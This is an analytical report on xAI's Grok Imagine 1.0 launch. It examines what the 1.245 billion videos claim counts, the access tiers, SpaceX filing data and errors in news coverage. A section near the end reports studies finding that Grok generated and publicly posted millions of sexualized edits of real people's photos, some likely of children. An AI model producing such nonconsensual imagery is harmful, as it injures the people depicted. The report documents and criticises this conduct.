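# Grok Imagine 1.0: how much it was used and who could use it

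## What xAI announced on 2 February 2026

Grok Imagine makes short videos and still images from written instructions. It belongs to xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, which also makes the Grok chatbot. On 2 February 2026, xAI released version 1.0 with a short post on the social network X. xAI advertised longer and sharper clips and wrote that Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days. It ended the post with an open invitation to try the new version. xAI did not explain how it counted the videos and attached no conditions to the invitation, so both the figure and the invitation need checking.

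### xAI, Grok and X

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot inside X, the network that used to be Twitter. Musk controlled both companies, and in March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. From then on one company ran the chatbot, the video tool and the network where many people posted the results. An X user can ask Grok for a clip and share it without leaving the site. People can also use Grok through its own apps and website.

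xAI's ownership changed again on the day of the Imagine release, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it had acquired xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited people familiar with the deal, who valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk's statement focused on data centers in orbit, and Gerut noticed that it did not mention Grok. Both firms were privately held at the time, so there were no public accounts against which to check the usage figure xAI had chosen to post. SpaceX went public that June, and its filing for the offering disclosed user and subscriber numbers that xAI's post had not included.

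SpaceX has since renamed xAI twice, to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October. In November, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that the company had laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team.

### From a prompt to a clip

To make a video, a user types a description, called a prompt, and the system generates a matching clip. Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise in every frame and remove it in repeated steps, each guided by the prompt, until a coherent video remains. The user can also supply a still image, such as an old family photograph, which the model uses as the starting frame before generating the motion that follows.

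The benchmark paper *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) ran Grok Imagine in this second way, with one still frame and a text prompt, and lists its output as 24 frames a second at 1,280 by 720 pixels. xAI disclosed nothing about the technology inside Imagine 1.0 or how the company built it, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so it is only an assumption that Grok Imagine follows the usual design.

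The terms 720p and 480p refer to the number of pixel rows in each frame. For Grok Imagine, 720p means 1,280 by 720 pixels and 480p means 854 by 480, so a 720p frame has about 2.25 times as many pixels. The difference is fairly obvious on a television but easy to miss on a phone. 720p is the lowest high-definition resolution, and most phones record video at a higher one.

Each request runs on racks of specialized chips in a data center, not on the user's device, according to *Measured from the feed*, a study of the environmental cost of AI video by Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026). The study cites a measurement of roughly 90 watt-hours for one short clip, nearly thirty times the energy of generating an image. This gives companies a reason to limit video more tightly than text, usually with a quota on how many generations a user may run in a given period, such as a day.

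### The post, claim by claim

The announcement is only a few lines long, and TechSpot (2026) reproduced it in full, along with several follow-up posts. xAI called the release "our biggest leap yet" and then listed what was new: "1.0 unlocks 10-second videos, 720p resolution, and dramatically better audio."

Grok Imagine 1.0 did offer ten-second clips, but Musk had already announced them on X on 21 January, twelve days earlier, in a post that also promised "much better audio". Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026) reported that he was reposting a user who wrote that the full rollout was still to come and that people could not yet choose a clip's length. So some users had the longer clips before xAI used the name 1.0, and the February post marks when xAI was ready to offer them generally.

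Oliver Campbell of the game company Capcom posted a clip of a cartoon character in a realistic, fast-moving scene. He was impressed that the tool could combine the two styles coherently, but said the picture degraded over time and became "very messy at 10 seconds". Other early users made longer videos by joining clips. Dogan Ural, xAI's creative ambassador, assembled a 50-second film about an android that plays the cello.

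The 720p resolution is the easiest claim to verify, because it can be measured from a video file. It may also be the newest item in the list, since Musk had promised only "better video" in his January post. xAI did not state the previous resolution. It wrote in a follow-up that videos were "now longer and higher resolution", and Storyboard18 (2026) described earlier versions as lower in quality, also without giving a number.

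"Dramatically better audio" is harder to test because xAI offered no measure of it. The tool had produced clips with synchronized sound since its first release in August 2025, and version 0.9, released that October, could match speech to a character's lips, as the Korean site Startup Recipe (2025) described. The improvements xAI promised in February were voices with more emotion and background music that fits the scene.

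Early reactions support a modest version of this, though two prompts and a handful of promotional clips are weak evidence either way. In *6 New Features of Grok Imagine 1.0*, Dogra (2026) tried one prompt set at a tea stall in a future Indian city and another with a pair of talking dragons. Dogra liked the dragons' deep voices and roars but judged both videos far from perfect. TechSpot found that lip syncing was still a problem in the clips xAI had picked to show off the audio.

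In another follow-up, xAI claimed a "huge leap in prompt following", including the ability to act on further instructions after the first result. Storyboard18 said this lets a user adjust a scene without starting over. Such revisions may also add to the usage figure, because a person who revises a scene five times may have generated six videos to get one.

xAI's announcement said, "Imagine has generated 1.245 billion videos in the last 30 days alone." It did not define what counted as a video or give a number of users. Because the 30 days ended with the release, the total mostly reflects older versions of the tool, along with some ten-second clips from late January, and does not measure how popular version 1.0 became.

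The announcement ended with the words "Try it now" and a link. eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) gives the destination as grok.com/imagine, the tool's page on the Grok website. Musk reposted the announcement the same day and wrote, "Grok Imagine version 1.0 is now in wide release".

### Ten seconds, up from what?

News reports disagree about the previous limit on video length. In January, Gizbot's *Elon Musk's xAI Enables 10-sec Video Generation on Grok Imagine* put it at five seconds and reported that xAI had confirmed doubling it, but quoted no statement from the company. Dunya News' *xAI launches 10-second video generation in Grok Imagine* (2026) also gives five seconds. The two articles are so similar, down to the remark that users need no extra tools, that they probably count as one source.

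The evidence for a previous limit of six seconds is stronger. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* described clips of around six seconds at the August 2025 launch, and Dogra gave six as the previous limit the day after version 1.0 came out. Sultanli (2025), in *xAI has launched a video and image generator for iOS*, relayed a TechCrunch report that the original tool could make videos of up to 15 seconds, which would make the later ten-second limit a reduction. But the same article noted that the examples people shared mostly ran for about six seconds, and clips that users posted are better evidence of what the tool did than a stated maximum.

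Neither xAI's announcement nor Musk's January post gives the old length, but six seconds is the more likely figure. xAI may have changed the limit between August and January, in which case both figures could be right for different months. If the old limit was six seconds, it rose by two-thirds, and Gizbot's "doubling" overstates the change.

At 24 frames a second, a six-second clip has 144 frames and a ten-second clip has 240. If the older clips were 480p, which is plausible but which xAI did not state, a full-length clip in version 1.0 has about 3.75 times as many pixels as before. The computing required probably grew by more than that. Coignion and colleagues note that in current models the energy for a video rises almost quadratically as resolution and duration increase. Nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok Imagine scales the same way. If it does, the new clips were much more expensive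 to give away than the old ones.

### What xAI left out

xAI named no price in the post. Nor did it say which subscription a person needed, if any, or how many videos each user could make. An ordinary reader who saw "Try it now" next to Musk's "wide release" could reasonably expect to follow the link and make a ten-second 720p clip. Strictly, neither man nor company had promised that. A film in wide release still sells tickets.

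When xAI introduced version 0.9 on 7 October 2025, it wrote that the model was "available for free on all our products". The February post does not include that phrase. The omission may mean little in a promotional post, but anyone who called version 1.0 free based on xAI's own statements was relying on what xAI had said about version 0.9.

People could pay for Grok Imagine through two kinds of subscription. SuperGrok is xAI's subscription to Grok itself, and by March 2026 the company sold it in Lite, standard and Heavy versions. X Premium and Premium+ are subscriptions to the social network that include some Grok features. At the August 2025 launch, xAI gave access only to SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers. The free tier is whatever a registered user can generate without paying for any of these subscriptions.

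The post did not say who could use version 1.0, and other accounts differed. On the day of the release, Social Media Today (2026) said readers might produce some impressive videos with the tool "if you're a paying X user". A day later, Dogra wrote that version 1.0 was arriving as part of SuperGrok and that people would need the premium version of Grok to use it. In January, however, Dunya News had described the ten-second upgrade as free through the Grok app and website. DeepLearning.AI's article lists version 1.0 as free for "X Basic and Premium users", with longer videos for Premium. Basic is a paid X subscription that is cheaper than Premium, so "free" there seems to mean at no extra charge to subscribers. Some of these accounts may describe different ways to access the same tool, or different weeks.

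## Working out what the 1.245 billion figure counts

Anyone can work out which 30 days xAI's figure covers, to within a day or two, but it is harder to tell what xAI counted as a video. For some kinds of clip, only the company knows whether it counted them.

### The 30 days before the release

xAI published the figure on 2 February 2026, and the 30 full days before that run from 3 January to 1 February. The edges are a little soft, because someone at xAI may have pulled the number before the day of the announcement. That would hardly matter, since one average day is only about 3% of the total.

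Given these dates, the total mostly reflects earlier versions. Cliprise's *Grok Imagine 1.0 Goes Public* (2026), an article from a platform that offers Grok Imagine's image model to its users, correctly treats the number as a baseline from before the release.

The figure probably includes some output from the new system. Musk announced ten-second clips on 21 January. King of Computer Media's *Major Breakthrough! xAI Unveils Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) embeds a 27 January post in which a Japanese user called MISA thanked him for the option to choose that length. Storyboard18 also reported that Musk described the system as "now in wide release", which may mean it had a narrower release beforehand.

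On 28 January, five days before the window closed, xAI also opened a paid API that lets developers call the model from their own software. According to TestingCatalog (2026), developers could request 720p video and clips of up to 15 seconds from the start, so the API may have been running the new model before xAI called it 1.0.

xAI published no breakdown by version, but a generous assumption gives a limit. Suppose that output was even across the month and that every clip from 21 January onward came from the new system. The older versions would still account for 18 of the 30 days, or roughly 750 million videos.

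### Videos, not people or posts

The figure counts generated videos. A person who makes 500 clips in a month adds 500 to the total, even if nobody else sees them. The same 1.245 billion could come from about 125 million people making ten clips each or about 12.5 million making a hundred each, so the total doesn't show whether Grok Imagine had many light users or fewer heavy ones.

Reports soon blurred what the figure counted. xAI had written that Imagine generated the videos, but TechSpot wrote that "users have created" them, which assumes that a person asked for every clip. Noqta's *xAI's Grok Imagine Hits 1.2 Billion Videos in a Month* (2026) went further and took the number as a sign of "massive user adoption", which may be true but cannot be established from a count of videos.

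SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its June share offering, defines a monthly active user as a registered person who used Grok or X in a browser or mobile app at least once in a 30-day period. The person with 500 clips would therefore count as one user. SpaceX tries to avoid counting someone twice for using both services, and it warns that the result is an estimate. The prospectus's glossary has entries for "Imagine" and "daily posts", but none for a generated video.

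The total also doesn't show how many clips people posted. SpaceX's definition of daily posts doesn't help much, because it covers both media that users share on X and the "generative capabilities" that Grok provides to a user. The second phrase is vague, so a clip that its maker never shared may or may not count.

Many clips were probably discarded attempts. DeepLearning.AI's article *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* notes that getting the intended video usually takes many rounds of revising the prompt. If, for illustration, people made five attempts for each clip they kept, they kept about 249 million clips that month.

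On the day of the release, Social Media Today asked how many of the 1.245 billion were sexual and how many showed people who would not have agreed to appear. xAI did not break the total down by content either.

### What might be in the total

xAI's developer documentation is the best public guide to how its system records a video, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about January. It covers the API and not the apps, where most of the clips presumably came from. It is also too recent. The most detailed page, *Video Generation*, uses the company's later name, SpaceXSI, and mainly describes a newer model, version 1.5.

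**Failed and blocked videos.** Each request the API accepts becomes a job that ends as "done" or "failed". A job can fail because the service is overloaded, an internal error occurs or moderation blocks the content. In ordinary English, a failed job has not generated a video. If xAI counted all jobs and one in ten failed, the number of finished videos would be about 1.12 billion.

A video can fall in between if the system generates it but a filter then withholds it from the user. xAI's sample code includes a check for this. xAI was tightening its restrictions on Grok during January, so blocked and filtered clips may have been unusually common in these 30 days.

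*xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 ships 720p video generation* (The Biggish, 2026) reported, without giving a source, that failed generations counted against a user's daily quota. If this is correct, xAI kept at least one counter that included failures, but it may not have used that counter for its announcement.

Some prompts may have produced more than one video. Through the API, each request returns one video, so a developer who wants three variations sends three requests. The apps may work differently. If they had returned two videos for every prompt, 1.245 billion videos would have come from about 620 million prompts. The videos would have cost xAI just as much to make, but demand would be half what the figure suggests.

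Animating a still picture takes very little input. Tech Dev Notes, which documented the 2025 app, described uploading a photo from the camera roll to get a six-second clip. In the current API, a written prompt is optional when the request includes an image.

Someone who uploads a photo to animate it has clearly asked for a video, but the app may also have made clips without a request, for instance when a user merely opened a picture. xAI has not said whether its total includes such clips or how many there were. Of all the gaps in the definition, this one could change the total's meaning most. If those clips were counted, each extra picture that people looked at could have added a video, and the total would partly reflect how xAI designed its app.

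Editing a clip produces a new version of it. In one example in xAI's *Video Overview*, an edit adds a silver necklace to a woman in a video. The user then has two nearly identical clips, and a simple count of outputs would include both.

An extension continues a clip from its last frame, and the API returns the old and new parts joined in one file. Extending a six-second clip by ten seconds gives a 16-second video. xAI could reasonably count that as one video or as two, and adding the lengths of the original and extended files would count the first six seconds twice.

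However, extensions probably made little difference in January. Cliprise dates the app's "Extend from Frame" feature to 2 March, a month after the window closed. Until then, people could join separate clips by hand, and each clip was an ordinary generation. The 50-second android film that Dogan Ural made for the release needed at least five clips at the ten-second limit.

The 1.245 billion total plausibly includes videos that developers and outside platforms requested through the API in the last five days of the window. xAI attributed the videos to "Imagine", which SpaceX's glossary defines as an image and video generation system rather than an app. SpaceX lists the API among the ways to reach it.

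The API's price suggests that few of the videos were made through it. Cliprise gives the price as $0.05 per second of video, or 30 cents for six seconds. If a tenth of the total had come through the API, customers would have owed about $37 million for five days, or $7.5 million a day. SpaceX reported revenue of $818 million for its whole AI segment, which includes X, in the first three months of 2026, or about $9 million a day. A video API in its first week is very unlikely to have brought in most of that, though xAI could have given some usage away.

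### The figure as a rate and as footage

If xAI's figure is accurate, 1.245 billion videos in 30 days is 41.5 million a day, or about 480 a second. DeepLearning.AI's article cites a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in which version 1.0 took an average of 110 seconds to make a video. At that speed, xAI's computers would have had about 53,000 videos in progress at any moment. The older and shorter clips may well have been faster to make, which would lower the number in progress.

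A 30-day total doesn't show whether daily output rose or fell. Steady output of 41.5 million a day gives 1.245 billion, but so does 60 million a day for the first half of the month and 23 million a day for the second. This matters for January because partway through the month xAI changed who could use Grok's image tools.

Converting the count into hours of footage requires an average length, which xAI did not give. Six seconds is a sensible assumption for the older versions, since it is the likelier old limit. King of Computer Media gives six seconds as the limit for free users even after the release. Only Cliprise puts the earlier maximum at eight seconds.

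At six seconds each, the videos add up to 7.47 billion seconds, which is about 2.1 million hours. Someone who watched them one after another without sleeping would need 237 years. The answer moves a good deal with the assumed length:

| Average length | Total footage | Time to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.7 million hours | 197 years |
| 6 seconds | 2.1 million hours | 237 years |
| 7.6 seconds | 2.6 million hours | 300 years |
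| 8 seconds | 2.8 million hours | 316 years |
| 10 seconds | 3.5 million hours | 395 years |

The 7.6-second row again assumes even output, with six-second clips until 20 January and ten-second clips for everyone after that. It is a reasonable upper limit for the apps, since many people surely kept making shorter clips. The ten-second row applies the advertised length of version 1.0 to videos that mostly came before it. If the real average was six seconds, this row overstates the footage by about two-thirds.

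### How reports got the number wrong

The Biggish wrote at the top of its article that the platform had made the videos "in its first 30 days", but further down it gives the correct period, "the past 30 days". Despite the 1.0 label, Grok Imagine was about five months old when that period began. Pulse Kenya (2025) reported that xAI had removed the paywall on video generation for Grok app users as early as 7 August 2025.

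AI Productivity's *xAI's Grok Imagine Now Generates 10-Second Videos With Synced Audio* (2026) made a related error. It correctly worked out 41.5 million clips a day but said that Grok Imagine had produced them since version 1.0 launched on 2 February. This is impossible, because xAI published the total that same day. The article also covers an update from 2 March, so it was written about a month after the release, when xAI's undated phrase "the last 30 days" would have meant most of February.

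Other people attributed the figure directly to the new version. Ethan He, who had posted the API's specifications on X two days earlier, wrote on 2 February that "Grok Imagine 1.0" had generated 1.2 billion videos in the last 30 days. In xAI's own post, "1.0" is the subject of the sentence about new features, and "Imagine" is the subject of the sentence about usage. Ethan He's post lost that distinction by adding the version number to the product's name.

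Noqta's version, "January 2026 alone", is a much less serious error. January shares 29 days with the actual 30-day window, and dividing by 31 days instead of 30 lowers the daily rate only from 41.5 million to about 40.2 million.

A worse error is to get the size of the number wrong. The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) gave the total as "1,245 billion", directly above an embedded copy of xAI's post with the right number. In English the comma separates thousands, so this is 1.245 trillion videos, a thousand times too many. The mistake probably happened because the three digits after the decimal point look like a group of thousands. Many European languages use a decimal comma, but the article is in English and writes "1.0" with a point. The total is also implausible, since 1.245 trillion videos in a month would be about five a day for every person on Earth.

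King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese site, put "12 Billion Videos" in its headline but 1.245 billion in the text. The article is translated from Chinese, which has a single word, 億, for a hundred million, so 1.245 billion is 12.45 億. The translation almost certainly kept the 12 and replaced 億 with "billion", which made the total about ten times too large. The site updated the page in August 2026 but left the 12 billion in the headline.

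## Checking the figure against other evidence

SpaceX reported in the prospectus for its June share offering that Grok Imagine had produced "approximately 10 billion images and over 2 billion videos per month, on average" in the first quarter of the year. The 30 days that xAI counted fall entirely within that quarter, so one figure can be checked against the other.

### A second count, from SpaceX

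SpaceX's average of 2 billion videos a month is at least 60% higher than xAI's count of 1.245 billion in 30 days. That average comes to 6 billion videos for the quarter. Subtracting xAI's count leaves about 4.76 billion for the other 60 days, or 79 million a day, compared with 41.5 million a day during xAI's 30 days. If both counts are right and cover the same things, daily output nearly doubled.

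All but two of those 60 days came after the release of version 1.0, so the prospectus is better evidence of heavy use of the new version than xAI's announcement is. The prospectus doesn't show that the new version caused the growth, because the number of people using Grok's AI features also rose by 31% over the quarter. That rise is too small to explain a near doubling on its own, so people would also have had to make more videos each.

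SpaceX may instead have counted differently. For example, clip extensions, which became available in the app on 2 March, could have raised the count even if people started no more clips than before.

SpaceX's management is responsible for the number. Under US law, a company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in a prospectus even if the mistake was innocent, so SpaceX had more reason to be careful there than xAI had in a promotional post. Even so, outsiders may not have checked the count. Auditors give an opinion on the financial statements, but SpaceX reported the number of videos in its description of the business.

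The regulator doesn't vouch for the number either. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 1 June version of the prospectus, carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed on the adequacy or accuracy" of the document. It also warns that some statistics rest on management's estimates. A company should need less guesswork to count its own videos than to forecast a market, but "over 2 billion" is still a rounded figure, given without an explanation of how it was calculated.

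The two counts also come from the same company's records. The second makes it unlikely that xAI misplaced a decimal point or made up a number for one post, but it doesn't resolve the problems of definition. If xAI's system records failed jobs or clips that nobody requested, both totals are probably too high.

### Did xAI have the computers for it?

Electricity use provides a rough check that does not depend on how xAI counts. Coignion and colleagues cite a measurement of about 90 watt-hours for a short AI clip. At that rate, 41.5 million clips a day would use 3.7 gigawatt-hours a day, or a constant draw of about 156 megawatts. SpaceX reported that, at the end of March, the chips installed in its AI data centers could draw 1.0 gigawatt. Grok Imagine would have needed around 16% of that in January, and about 25% at the higher average rate for the whole quarter.

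These shares are large but possible. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, since the 90 watt-hour figure may not apply to Grok Imagine, whose older clips were short and probably low-resolution. SpaceX's gigawatt figure also measures installed capacity rather than actual use. xAI needed many of the same chips to train new versions of Grok, and it may have had fewer chips in January than in March.

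The accounts don't rule the figure out either, though they suggest that xAI made videos for far less than it charged developers. SpaceX's AI segment reported $456 million in cost of revenue for the quarter. Spread over 6 billion videos, that is 7.6 cents each, about a quarter of the 30 cents that a six-second clip cost through the API. That sum also had to cover 30 billion images, the chatbot and payments to people who post on X. But SpaceX books a lot of chip depreciation under research and development, a separate $2.4 billion expense that may include some of the cost of making videos.

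### Videos per user and per subscriber

SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly active users of X and Grok as of 31 March 2026. About 117 million of them had used Grok's AI features, a figure SpaceX worked out from the source of their requests to its servers. The other 433 million or so had not used those features in the previous 30 days, although SpaceX calls all 550 million "monthly active AI users" in one passage. The 117 million is the better figure to compare with the number of videos, but it still includes people who only chatted with Grok.

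SpaceX also had about 6.3 million paying subscribers, roughly 4.4 million to a version of X Premium and 1.9 million to a version of SuperGrok. Social Media Today calculated that fewer than 1% of X's users pay for X Premium. Even if every subscriber used Grok, only about 5% of Grok's users would be paying subscribers.

Based on these totals, xAI's 1.245 billion videos average about 10.6 per Grok user. If subscribers had made all of them, the average would be 198 per subscriber, or between six and seven a day. But SpaceX counted these people two months after xAI's window closed on 1 February. SpaceX also gave totals for 31 December, three days before the window opened, so the true ratios probably lie between the two columns below.

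| Who made the videos, if only this group did | Videos each, using December totals | Videos each, using March totals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone active on X or Grok (520 million, then 550 million) | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Users of Grok's AI features (89 million, then 117 million) | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| All paying subscribers (4.9 million, then 6.3 million) | 254 | 198 |
| SuperGrok subscribers (0.9 million, then 1.9 million) | 1,383 | 655 |

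If the number of Grok users grew steadily, there were about 99 million by the end of the period, and they made an average of between 12 and 13 videos each. That average is plausible, since someone trying the tool for the first time can make a dozen clips in one session by rewording the prompt a few times.

The prospectus's count of two billion videos a month is a better match for the March user totals, because both describe the same quarter. It works out to about 17 videos a month per Grok user, or 317 per subscriber.

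These averages can't show how the output was split between free and paying users. If the 6.3 million subscribers made 100 videos each in the 30 days, they made 630 million, about half the total, and the other 111 million Grok users made five or six each. If subscribers made 20 each, they accounted for a tenth of the total, and free users made about ten each. Both cases seem plausible, and both fit SpaceX's totals.

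The video total may also include clips that developers made through the API, which SpaceX's count of active users doesn't cover. SpaceX describes its active users as part of a larger set of 1.3 billion accounts, which it says may include bots and fake accounts, so some of the "users" who averaged 10.6 videos may not be people.

The prospectus also helps show whether the count of daily posts includes clips that nobody shared, which SpaceX's definitions leave unclear. SpaceX reports approximately 350 million posts a day, but twelve billion images and videos a month is about 400 million a day. The count of posts therefore can't include everything Grok Imagine made, and it probably includes only a small part, since it also covers everything people wrote on X. Most of what Grok Imagine generated seems never to have been posted on X.

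### More than Sora, Veo and the others combined?

On the day of the release, the xAI employee Ethan He wrote that Grok Imagine had generated more videos than "Sora, Veo, and others combined". Sora was OpenAI's video generator and Veo is Google's. King of Computer Media also wrote that the total "is believed to surpass" the combined output of such competitors. It didn't say who believed this, and it printed Ethan He's post just below, so it is probably not an independent source.

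Ethan He gave no numbers for the rivals. For the statement to be true, they must together have made fewer than 1.245 billion videos in the same 30 days. "Others" presumably includes Kling (the generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou) and perhaps Runway. If it also includes models that people download and run on their own computers, nobody has a complete count.

A fair comparison would need a January figure from each company. xAI's figure covers one month, but companies often announce how many videos a tool has made since its launch. If a rival announced 600 million videos after a year and a half, its average would be 33 million a month. That is less than 3% of Grok Imagine's 1.245 billion, although the rival's total is almost half that number. The average would understate the rival's current output if most of its videos were recent. Subtracting one of the rival's running totals from another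 about 30 days later would avoid this problem.

Even then, the companies would have to count videos the same way. If a rival counted only finished clips that someone had asked for, and xAI counted every video its system produced, xAI could report a higher figure without having more demand.

Without monthly counts from OpenAI, Google and Kuaishou, Ethan He's claim about his employer's product can't be confirmed. It is plausible, though, because xAI had put its generator inside a social network that, together with Grok, had over 500 million monthly users.

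In March, OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026), and Musk responded that xAI was "doubling down" on Grok Imagine. The closure is weak evidence about how many videos Sora had produced two months earlier, because a company can close a popular service if each video costs too much to make.

### The sexualized images on X

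Around the turn of the year, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, often to put them in bikinis or undress them. Grok posted the results publicly, so outside researchers could examine them. Their studies are the best evidence of what Grok produced in January, but they cover still images, not videos.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online abuse, published the most widely reported estimate on 22 January. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the Center used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had publicly posted on X over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center judged 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) to be sexualized, which scales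 up to an estimated 3,002,712 of all the images.

Of the sampled images, 101 were sexualized and likely showed children, which scales up to 23,338.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the totals to 190 sexualized images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds. These rates match the totals over 11 days. Engadget gives the dates as 29 December to 9 January, which is 12 days counting both ends, so the period probably ended on 8 January.

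The sample was large enough that chance matters little for the main result. With 20,000 random images, the margin of error on 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images on the estimate of 3 million. The estimate for children is less precise because each of the 101 images stands for about 231 others. Allowing for chance alone, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification is a bigger source of doubt. "Sexualized" is a judgment, and a classifier that is slightly too strict or too lenient makes the same mistake across the whole sample, which no margin of error reflects. Other studies used other definitions and got different shares:

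- The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized imagery of women. The Center's 65% also covers men and children, so part of the gap comes from what each was counting. The Decoder gives the period for the 1.8 million as nine days.
- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53%, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A person in a swimsuit isn't necessarily sexualized, so this measures something a little different.
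- The researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualized share at 85%, according to an early January article by TechSpot (2026).

Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found a much lower rate on 31 December, roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports this as a conservative estimate. Copyleaks counted only nonconsensual images in the stream it observed, while the Center estimated all sexualized images across X.

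The shares vary a lot, but every study found that sexual or revealing pictures were a very large part of what Grok posted on X in those days. Applying the 65% to xAI's videos and concluding that some 800 million of them were sexual would still be a mistake. Only six of the Center's 11 days fall within the period xAI's figure covers. The sample also came from the height of a fad for this kind of picture, and people may ask for different things in a public reply than in an app.

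If Grok Imagine made 10 billion images a month at a steady rate, it made about 3.7 billion in 11 days, and the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X would be about one in 800 of them. The rate in early January may have been lower than the average for the quarter, but even at 2.5 billion a month, the public images would be only one in 200. The Center's sample represents what Grok posted publicly on X very well, but it can't represent the private output, which was most of the total.

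The share of sexual content in Grok's standalone app could be lower than on X, or it could be higher because other people can't see what users generate there. Nobody outside xAI can draw a random sample from the app. Indicator notes that what is visible on X is only part of the problem, and that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, people had also used the app to generate sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

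### Why people made so many videos

One explanation for the volume, supported by decent evidence, is that Grok Imagine was a good tool at a good price. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that when version 1.0 came out, Artificial Analysis ranked it first for making videos from text and from images, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1. The ranking comes from people who compare pairs of videos without knowing which model made them. The article also describes Grok Imagine as slower than some competitors but generally cheaper.

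The scores were closer in a second ranking, by LM Arena. It put Grok Imagine first for animating images, with 1,400 points to Veo 3.1's 1,395, and fourth for making videos from text, nine points behind Veo 3.1. LM Arena uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. A five-point lead means people would prefer Grok Imagine's video about 50.7% of the time, which is practically a tie, and a nine-point gap is also very small.

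In blind comparisons, version 1.0 did about as well as its best competitors. But most of the 1.245 billion videos were made with older versions, which those comparisons didn't cover, and a good result doesn't show what people wanted the tool for.

The number of SuperGrok subscribers also grew in the first quarter, from 0.9 million to 1.9 million. That suggests many people found something in Grok worth paying for, although the March total includes subscribers to a cheaper Lite version that SpaceX didn't list in its December total. The increase also doesn't show whether they were paying for videos, or for what kind.

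King of Computer Media's editor added a note to the article saying the volume was "mainly the NSFW content and free access". (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual material.) The editor gave no data, but other people had similar suspicions. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, pointed to how xAI had distributed the tool. He said in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* that earlier apps for undressing people in photos "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

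SpaceX warned investors that features such as Grok's "Spicy" mode, which generates racier images with fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. It had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses as of December, some of which could come from complaints about sexualized images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. This shows that sexual content was a legal risk, but it doesn't show that such content made up most of the output, because a few thousand sexualized images can be enough for a very expensive lawsuit.

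Output after January is some evidence against the narrowest version of this explanation, that undressing real people was the main reason for Grok Imagine's volume. If it had been, output should have fallen, or at least stopped growing, after X restricted the editing of people's photos on 14 January. SpaceX's quarterly average implies that output nearly doubled. The evidence is limited because Engadget reported that the standalone app could still undress real people after the change. It also doesn't rule out a large role for sexual videos of invented characters, which could have kept growing.

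The case for free access is stronger, at least if "free" means that another video cost the user nothing extra. At the API price of 30 cents each, the quarter's 6 billion videos would have cost $1.8 billion, more than twice the $818 million that SpaceX's whole AI segment took in, including advertising on X. People must have made most of the videos without paying or under a flat monthly subscription. They would surely have made far fewer at the API price, whether they were animating family photographs or making pornography.

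## Where people could use the tool, and the limits imposed in January 2026

At release, people could use Grok Imagine through X, the Grok apps for iOS and Android, grok.com/imagine, or other companies' software that called the API. In January, xAI and X had restricted some of these routes and left others open, and a lot of news coverage missed the difference.

### The routes to Grok Imagine

Within X, people could use Grok in two ways. They could open the Grok tab, which works like any other chatbot, or tag the bot's account, @Grok, in a public thread and get a reply there. Both require an X account. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's privacy investigation into both companies, explains how the two differ. Anyone can see what @Grok posts in a public thread, while what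 Grok makes in the tab stays private unless the user shares its web address.

It is less clear whether people could make videos inside X. According to WIRED's January article *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, Grok's website and app had video generation that was "not available on X". But Social Media Today had found a "Make video with Grok" option on still images in the X app in August 2025. Dunya News told readers in January to open Grok on X and switch on Imagine, and TechSpot wrote after the release that X users could prompt Grok for ten-second clips.

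WIRED probably meant @Grok's public replies, since its article compares those with the app. None of the other reports clearly describes @Grok answering a thread with a video.

Some of the confusion may also come from buttons in X that open Grok's own website. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, clicking it sent the user to grok.com, where they could edit the picture and download the result or post it on X. Someone who did this could reasonably say they had made the picture "on X", even though they had edited it on grok.com.

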